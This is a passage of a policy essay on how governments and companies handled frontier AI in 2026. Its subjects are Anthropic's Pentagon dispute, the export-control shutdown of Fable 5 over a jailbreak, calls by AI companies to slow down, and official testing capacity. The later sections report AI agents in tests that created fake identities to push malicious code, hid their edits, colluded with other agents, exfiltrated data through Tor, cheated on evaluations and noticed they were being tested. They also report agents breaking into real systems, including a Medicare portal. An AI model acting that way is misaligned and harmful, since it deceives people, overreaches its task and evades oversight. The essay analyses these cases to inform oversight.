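By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing Trump's wider ban or Hegseth's boycott, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported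 that the government was expected to appeal.

### Who should set limits on military use

Neither court had to decide who should set the limits on what the military does with AI. Hegseth said it should be the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". If every supplier could add its own rules, what the armed forces could do would depend on whose software they had bought. Many people might welcome Anthropic's two limits, but another company could use the same freedom to stop its models from helping to defend an ally its owner disliked.

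Commanders also need AI they can rely on. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of critical AI controlling its lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure how they may use it. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call in a crisis.

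Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. This is weaker evidence because he did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but it doesn't justify crippling the company that refused. A government with that power can decide what private citizens must help it do, in addition to controlling its own armed forces.

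Anthropic's defenders can add that "lawful" is a weak limit when the government largely interprets the law itself. The executive's own lawyers may decide whether a secret surveillance programme is legal, and a court may not hear of it for years. If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, as Davidson and colleagues fear, a developer's limits will be one of the few remaining ways for someone outside the government to say no. A state that can remove those limits by threatening the developer weakens this check just as people come to depend on it more.

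But Anthropic's limits were a poor check even before the Pentagon attacked them. The company chose them without any public vote, could abandon them at any time, and could not tell whether the military obeyed them. OpenAI's quick deal also showed that one company's refusal may achieve little. Hadshar and Davidson prefer several competing companies to a single project because rivals can expose one another's abuses. Competition gives less protection against a government, which can take its business to whichever company objects least. A single state project would offer even less protection, because no independent company could refuse an order or take the dispute to court.

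Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company, as did former military leaders and 149 former judges. These briefs could help a company resist unlawful punishment, but they could not make the Pentagon keep the two limits. Congress could do that by writing the limits into law. The limits would then bind every supplier and the military itself, and voters could change them, which they cannot do with a private contract.

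### Early access without a licence

While the lawsuits continued, the White House was deciding what role officials should have before a model's release. It withdrew a draft executive order in late May, and at the start of June Trump issued a slightly modified version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejects licensing. Developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and officials then run classified tests and keep the companies' information confidential. As Khan pointed out, OpenAI's blueprint, published the same week, asked for compulsory testing, so a leading developer was proposing stricter rules than the government.

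Early access can help officials find a dangerous ability before the public has the model. But a developer that expects a bad result can refuse to give access, and the scheme doesn't require it to delay the release if the tests go badly. The tests therefore work best with companies that are already cautious.

The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation about major launches. A company that needs government contracts, and has seen what happened to Anthropic, has good reason not to refuse. Such an arrangement would resemble the informal guidance Chinese companies receive. It could improve technical control by giving officials more information, but the public would not know what officials had asked for or allowed.

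Even the existing voluntary tests were politically delicate. The Commerce Department announced on a web page that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the tests, and took the page down shortly afterwards.

### How Fable 5 went offline

US officials restricted Fable 5 less than two weeks after the order. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, to selected organisations. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to tell Amodei that both models were now under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad.

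Fortune (2026) reported that the controls also covered foreign citizens inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 that night for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Such orders normally block future sales. This one applied to a product customers were already using, which made it look more like a recall, according to the Miami Herald. The executive order had rejected a licensing system, but Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreigner could use its best models.

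Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from doing certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) gave a more alarming account. It said Amazon had reportedly sent the administration a report on a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House was worried about China getting access. Withdrawing Fable 5 worldwide was probably excessive if users could only trick it into finding a few software flaws, but a fast shutdown was easier to defend if they could reach the full abilities of a model that Anthropic had kept from the public. The Cairo Review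 says officials may have had secret information about Chinese access, but that this was probably not their main reason for intervening.

Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

Export law was poorly suited to the danger. The order did not mention American criminals, who can use a jailbreak just as well as foreign ones, and it cut off Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model that needed fixing. The shutdown kept American attackers out only because Anthropic went further than the order required. Next time, companies might check every customer's citizenship instead. They would keep more business, but Americans could still exploit the flaw.

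Amodei published his proposal to give the government power to block models two days before Lutnick's letter. The Commerce Department used a similar power on his company without showing that it had met the conditions he proposed.

### Opposite demands from the same government

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, while the Commerce Department wanted more on Fable 5. By mid-June, as Axios observed, one department had labelled Anthropic too dangerous for the government's own use, and another had judged its best models too dangerous for foreigners. A government can have good reasons for both positions, since it may want to use a powerful tool and keep it from rivals. But that aim can conflict with keeping AI under human control. For example, using Claude in autonomous weapons before it was reliable enough would have weakened technical control, even if no foreigner got access to it.

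The Fable 5 order gives some support to the case for letting the government block dangerous models. Officials got a frontier model taken offline within hours, and the company obeyed although it disagreed. That power could matter a great deal if a model turned out to be dangerous after release, but it would work less well against a model that had copied itself to other computers. The order dealt with people misusing a model, so it is weak evidence that officials would notice an AI system escaping control, or know how to respond.

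The Pentagon dispute had the better outcome for political control, even though the government behaved worse in it. Anthropic kept its limits, the government had to disclose its reasons, and judges examined them in public and disagreed. When officials restricted Fable 5 in June, they acted on evidence that outsiders could not see. A lawsuit would have been little use, because Fable 5 was back in 19 days, while Anthropic's case against the Pentagon took more than six months to reach its main ruling in the appeals court. Officials need to act quickly in an emergency, but if a restriction ends before a court can rule on it, they have little reason to justify the next one.

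The Pentagon's conduct also made the Commerce Department's decision harder to trust. No public evidence shows that Lutnick wanted to punish Anthropic, and Amazon's warning gives a plausible security reason for the restriction. But the president had called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" less than four months earlier, so people could reasonably wonder whether the restriction was meant as punishment. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and also builds its own, which is another reason for an independent body to check the evidence.

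This distrust could also weaken technical control. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its newest model has reason to report it quickly if it expects officials to examine the flaw and ask for a proportionate repair. But a developer that is out of favour and expects an unexplained worldwide shutdown may try to fix the flaw quietly and hope nobody else finds it. Officials would then learn less about dangerous models, even though they had shown they could switch one off.

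The Cairo Review concludes that neither the law nor practice settles who may delay or restrict a frontier model. It says that intelligence agencies, White House officials, Anthropic and its cloud provider seem to have improvised the decision between them during the Fable 5 episode. It predicts that the confusion will lead to more formal government powers.

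## When AI companies asked to be slowed down

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, which the government had restricted. Four weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive and more than 1,200 other employees of frontier AI companies asked the same government to help build the means to slow the whole industry.

### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, asked Washington to "support an international effort" to develop tools for slowing all AI companies and countries together. It said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control them. It also said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone together. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a co-founder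 of Google DeepMind. The statement later reached 1,386 signatures.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This would require a neutral, government-backed body that could check that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned in a note added to his signature that pacing AI development would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

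OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. Its models had been trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said he had already talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. The statement was therefore partly the company's work, though employees signed it. In Congress, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer backed the statement within a week and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *STATEMENT* (2026).

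### The September request and Trump's refusal

In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was time to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, he thought the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic if the models had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

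Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders checking that they had.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

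Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also agreed. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI did too. Most of the people running the American AI race were now publicly saying it should slow down.

Trump refused. On 13 September he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that the people asking for them were warning of dangers that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). In the same post he said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY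 power over these companies", so he was not claiming that he lacked the authority to act.

China's government did not welcome the proposal either. A Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised the calls for a slowdown that day and complained of "fear-mongering".

David Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for anything in return. He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed a government approval process, because he thought the threat of lawsuits over harmful products already gave companies enough reason to be careful.

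On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing yourselves. Amodei called the accord "a start". Outside evaluators could help to verify a slowdown, but the accord does not set a common limit on speed, which the companies could not safely arrange themselves.

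### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Typical violations are agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit production. Anthropic and OpenAI can legally delay a model if each decides to independently. But an agreement that both will delay would benefit them much as a cartel benefits its members, because neither would risk losing customers to the other while those customers waited longer for a better product.

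Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court would not accept the argument that competition itself was the problem. AI companies could reply that they would still compete under a shared safety standard, and courts allow many such standards. This argument is stronger for a shared safety test than for an agreement to release nothing until a set date.

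Within days of the September calls, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this harmed people who pay for chatbots (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They drew their evidence from the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

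The case looks weak on the public evidence. The customers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and rivals can say similar things without making one. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators did not commit OpenAI to train anything more slowly. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays triple damages, and even a weak case is expensive to fight, so lawyers have good reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development with rivals. Days before the customers sued, Sacks had advised the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, which would go much further than the agreement the customers allege.

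Like Sacks, officials were unsympathetic to a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, after companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

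Independent experts mostly opposed an exemption too, but for a different reason. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what they would allow. The Chamber chose the contributors, so their answers do not measure opinion across the profession. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

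That is probably right about sharing test methods or warning one another of attacks, but it is less reassuring about an agreement on speed. Companies can learn from guidance what the regulators will do, but guidance would not stop customers from suing, as they did in September.

A compulsory rule would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with a rival. The president could also have acted without a new law, because the Defense Production Act lets him sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. He would have had to argue that a slowdown served national defence, and he believed the opposite. Without a rule or this defence, each company could still slow down, but only by itself.

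### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

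Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it promised not to use any new frontier model to research more capable AI within 14 days of training it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. The aim is to keep AI from building ever better AI faster than people can follow.

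He also wanted government to be able to block not just the release of dangerous models but also their training and internal use, so that the rules would cover accidents during research like the one at Hugging Face.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

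Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Under a limit, no company could go below a set perplexity without proving its safeguards. Perplexity is easy to calculate and, unlike a judgment about danger, gives rivals a number they can compare.

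Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but thought perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to manipulate. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and switch to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The model would become more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. Kaplan's objection also matters for safety, because reinforcement learning may teach models to pursue rewards by any means that works.

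OpenAI's plan also depends on companies agreeing with one another, so it leads straight back to antitrust law.

### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low.

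It comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI. The forecasters compare the dates when a capability arrives with and without a policy. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, they get a wide range of answers and report the middle one.

Two to three days is about 5 to 7 percent of a six-week delay. The effect is small because Anthropic put off one training run without stopping research. Its staff can spend the six weeks running experiments and improving their methods, then start the run in January with a better plan than they had in November.

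The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | Estimate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
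| 14-day wait for each model | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for each model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait for each model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |

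A company that cannot use its newest model for research keeps using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait would therefore gain about a third of a year, compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In his figures for the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small model improvement.

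The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they use the same model, so they are not independent. The AI Futures Project also has some reason to stress how little a short delay achieves, because it wants much longer ones. In July it proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The general result does not depend much on the project's model, though, because postponing one step of a process while everything else continues will usually delay the end by less than the postponement.

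A delay can also be useful because of the work done during it, even if it postpones nothing. Anthropic said it wanted six weeks to guard its weights and improve alignment. If better security stops a foreign government from stealing the next model, the delay will have been worth far more than two or three days. The estimate does not include that benefit.

Lifland would go much further than Amodei and pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, then try hard to reach a deal with China. He thinks it would take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei still considers a full pause impossible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A slowdown among American companies might be enough if the safety problem takes one or two years to solve, but if it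 takes ten, slowing down only in America would mostly give China time to catch up.

### Whether the companies meant it

Trump called the idea "a hoax". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question can also be used against him, because either the executives were frightened enough to accept heavy losses or they did not expect the rules to cost them much.

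Sacks preferred the second explanation. He repeated his charge of regulatory capture, and said AI companies also feared being sued if their products were used in a damaging cyberattack. The charge of regulatory capture has some merit, because a common limit on the pace of development would tend to help the leading companies stay ahead. But Musk and Meta's chief scientist also supported some form of pacing, and neither of their companies was clearly in the lead.

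The second charge does not fit Amodei's own proposals well. Sacks had objected to an approval process that would replace product liability. In November, Amodei wrote that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with them. A company seeking protection from liability would be unlikely to ask for these terms, although Amodei could propose them without knowing whether Congress would accept them.

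Other critics believe the fears are real but the actions are inadequate. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that Claude needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks. Mowshowitz criticises the strategy behind the offer. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that rivals copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz argues that the lead also gives them a reason to speed up.

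The companies' conduct that autumn gives the doubters plenty of evidence. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make its AI more independent, and the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and when it announced its training delay eleven days later, they rose about 8 percent in early trading (Parekh 2026, relaying Reuters). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost the company much. One morning's trading in a new and volatile share is weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity, but it suggests that he had not yet made the kind of sacrifice that would prove it.

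However, if a legal speed limit on AI development would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, it would do so even if some of its supporters hoped to profit from it. The companies' motives matter more for a waiver, because it would let them write the terms themselves.

### Whether government drove the race or failed to stop it

The refusal supports critics who expect governments to turn AI into a contest between states. American companies asked to be slowed down, and the president answered that the country had to beat China. He also had domestic reasons to refuse. By July, about 40 percent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a slowdown could have hurt millions of savers shortly before the midterm elections.

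But the race was under way before Trump refused to slow it. The July signatories blamed competition between companies as well as countries, and the faster progress that alarmed Amodei came from the companies' own use of AI in research. Officials had also restricted Anthropic's models in June, then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, as Nolan reported. These actions suggest that the government was not pushing every lab to move as fast as it could, but it let the race continue and kept in place the antitrust law that made it risky for the companies to agree among themselves to slow down.

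The other reading is that only government could have stopped the race. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies pace their development, with "little setup time". Trump has also claimed to have great power over the companies, and events in June showed that officials could take a model offline within hours. But export controls and delayed releases do not stop a company from training its next model in secret. To slow training, officials would probably need a different legal basis and regular access to the companies' data centres, and a company that objected could go to court.

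The word "only" is also too strong. Under antitrust law, Anthropic could have waited six months instead of six weeks, and OpenAI could have announced its own delay and watched what its rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that two companies that can see each other's progress might keep to a safe pace this way without an agreement. Anthropic's public delay could be a first move of that kind, but the delay is too short to show whether others would follow.

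Even so, the second reading fits the events better. Leaders of the main American labs said they wanted to go more slowly, but in eleven weeks the most any lab managed on its own was a delay that might hold back dangerous capabilities by a few days. A common rule could have done more, and only the government could impose one on all of them. The government could not have imposed a rule on China, however, and the main reason the president gave for refusing was that he was determined to stay ahead of China.

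## Whether governments are able to oversee frontier AI

To impose a common rule, a president would need officials who can measure what a model can do, find out quickly when one misbehaves, and make some of the world's richest companies obey. Governments have become good at measuring dangerous abilities. They are worse at learning about accidents, and Western governments have little experience enforcing rules on frontier AI.

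### What British testers found in November

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the strongest public record. It is a research organisation within the science ministry, founded in 2023. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It tests models by agreement with their developers and does not license them.

Much of its work uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range called The Last Ones. AISI reported that the model finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then introduced a much harder range, Zero Energy. It had stronger defences than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted weakness, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

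Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve straight successes are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate were only three in four, it would have had about a 3 percent chance of succeeding all twelve times.

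The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Turning off the safeguards makes sense, because a thief with the model weights could do the same. The lack of a security team is a bigger limitation, because an alert team has a good chance of noticing a 15-hour attack.

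AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in mid-November, a few days after AISI finished testing it. A regulator with the power to block the model would therefore have had good evidence in time to use it, although the public did not see AISI's results until about two weeks after the launch.

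Keeping the tests difficult enough may be a bigger problem than paying to run them. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, but AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models beat it the first time they tried, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to last much longer. Once every new model can solve a range, evaluators can't use it to tell which model is more dangerous.

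### When the testers lost control of a model

A cyber range tests whether a model can attack a network when told to. Loss of control depends more on what a model does unprompted, and AISI accidentally learned something about that.

In July 2026, AISI staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, AI agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's runs, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

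In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

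The agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's security team noticed only when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An error in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without this error.

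The incident is embarrassing for a government body whose job is to make AI safer. Its specialists knew they were handling dangerous models with the filters off, and still did not notice the incident for up to three days. But companies and private testers were making similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. AISI made its incident public on 4 August, a week after the alert, and has asked the independent evaluator METR to review it. The episode is a reason to inspect all testers, including official ones, but not to leave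 testing to the companies.

### Why a clean test can mislead

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. An official who only questioned the model about its values would have misjudged its behavior.

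Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes its actions are real. AISI has seen related problems elsewhere. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and in April an agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the institute and one of its operators.

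Even a model that never recognises a test could pass by chance. If it tries to escape human control in a fraction p of its runs, the probability that testers see at least one attempt in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, testers would have an 11 percent chance of seeing an attempt in 122 runs, the number in the July exercise. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance, whereas the public might use a popular model that many times in a minute. Testers can improve their odds by choosing situations that tempt a model to misbehave, but they have to guess which situations those are.

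A government can therefore be much more confident that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. This is another reason a power to block models would at first work better against hacking than against loss of control.

### The American center

In its blueprint, OpenAI proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test every leading American model. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is struggling, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, although the American economy is roughly eight times as large. Running one test 3,000 times on GPT-6.2 Astra, at the model's median price of $168 per run, would use a twentieth of CAISSI's annual budget.

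The center has also lost staff. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since.

CAISI cannot block a release or make a company hand over a model. It depends on voluntary agreements, including the early access that Trump's June order invites developers to offer. It can still do useful work this way. In July, it and AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading American models at hacking. In June, a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the center harder for a president to abolish, but Congress would still have to provide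 the money each year.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, with the center producing more findings and the White House suppressing some of them.

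Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began asking why. The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials have good reason to hide the details of a working attack, but AISI's reports suggest that they can do so and still tell the public which models they tested, under what conditions and with what result.

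The center's weakness is poor evidence of what the American government could do if it tried. Washington could fund an institute the size of AISI with a tiny part of its budget, and its intelligence agencies have deep expertise in hacking. Hiring the scarce specialists would be harder, because the labs can pay them far more.

### Learning about accidents in time

Officials cannot learn about an accident from tests done months before it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a health-data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, partly because OpenAI did not notice until August. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

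A law requiring OpenAI to report the breach within three days of discovering it would have shortened the wait in August and September, but not the delay in June and July, when the company did not yet know. Rules requiring developers to record their agents' actions and check those records promptly would address that longer delay. Better security at the portal might also have helped, since Australian officials could have spotted an intruder in their own system without relying on OpenAI.

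Existing American law would probably not have required a report of the break-in. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovering them. But it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had a reason to limit what must be reported, because trivial reports could overwhelm officials. Yet the break-in is the kind of minor accident officials would most want to hear about, since a more capable agent might do the same thing with worse results.

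### Europe's untried powers

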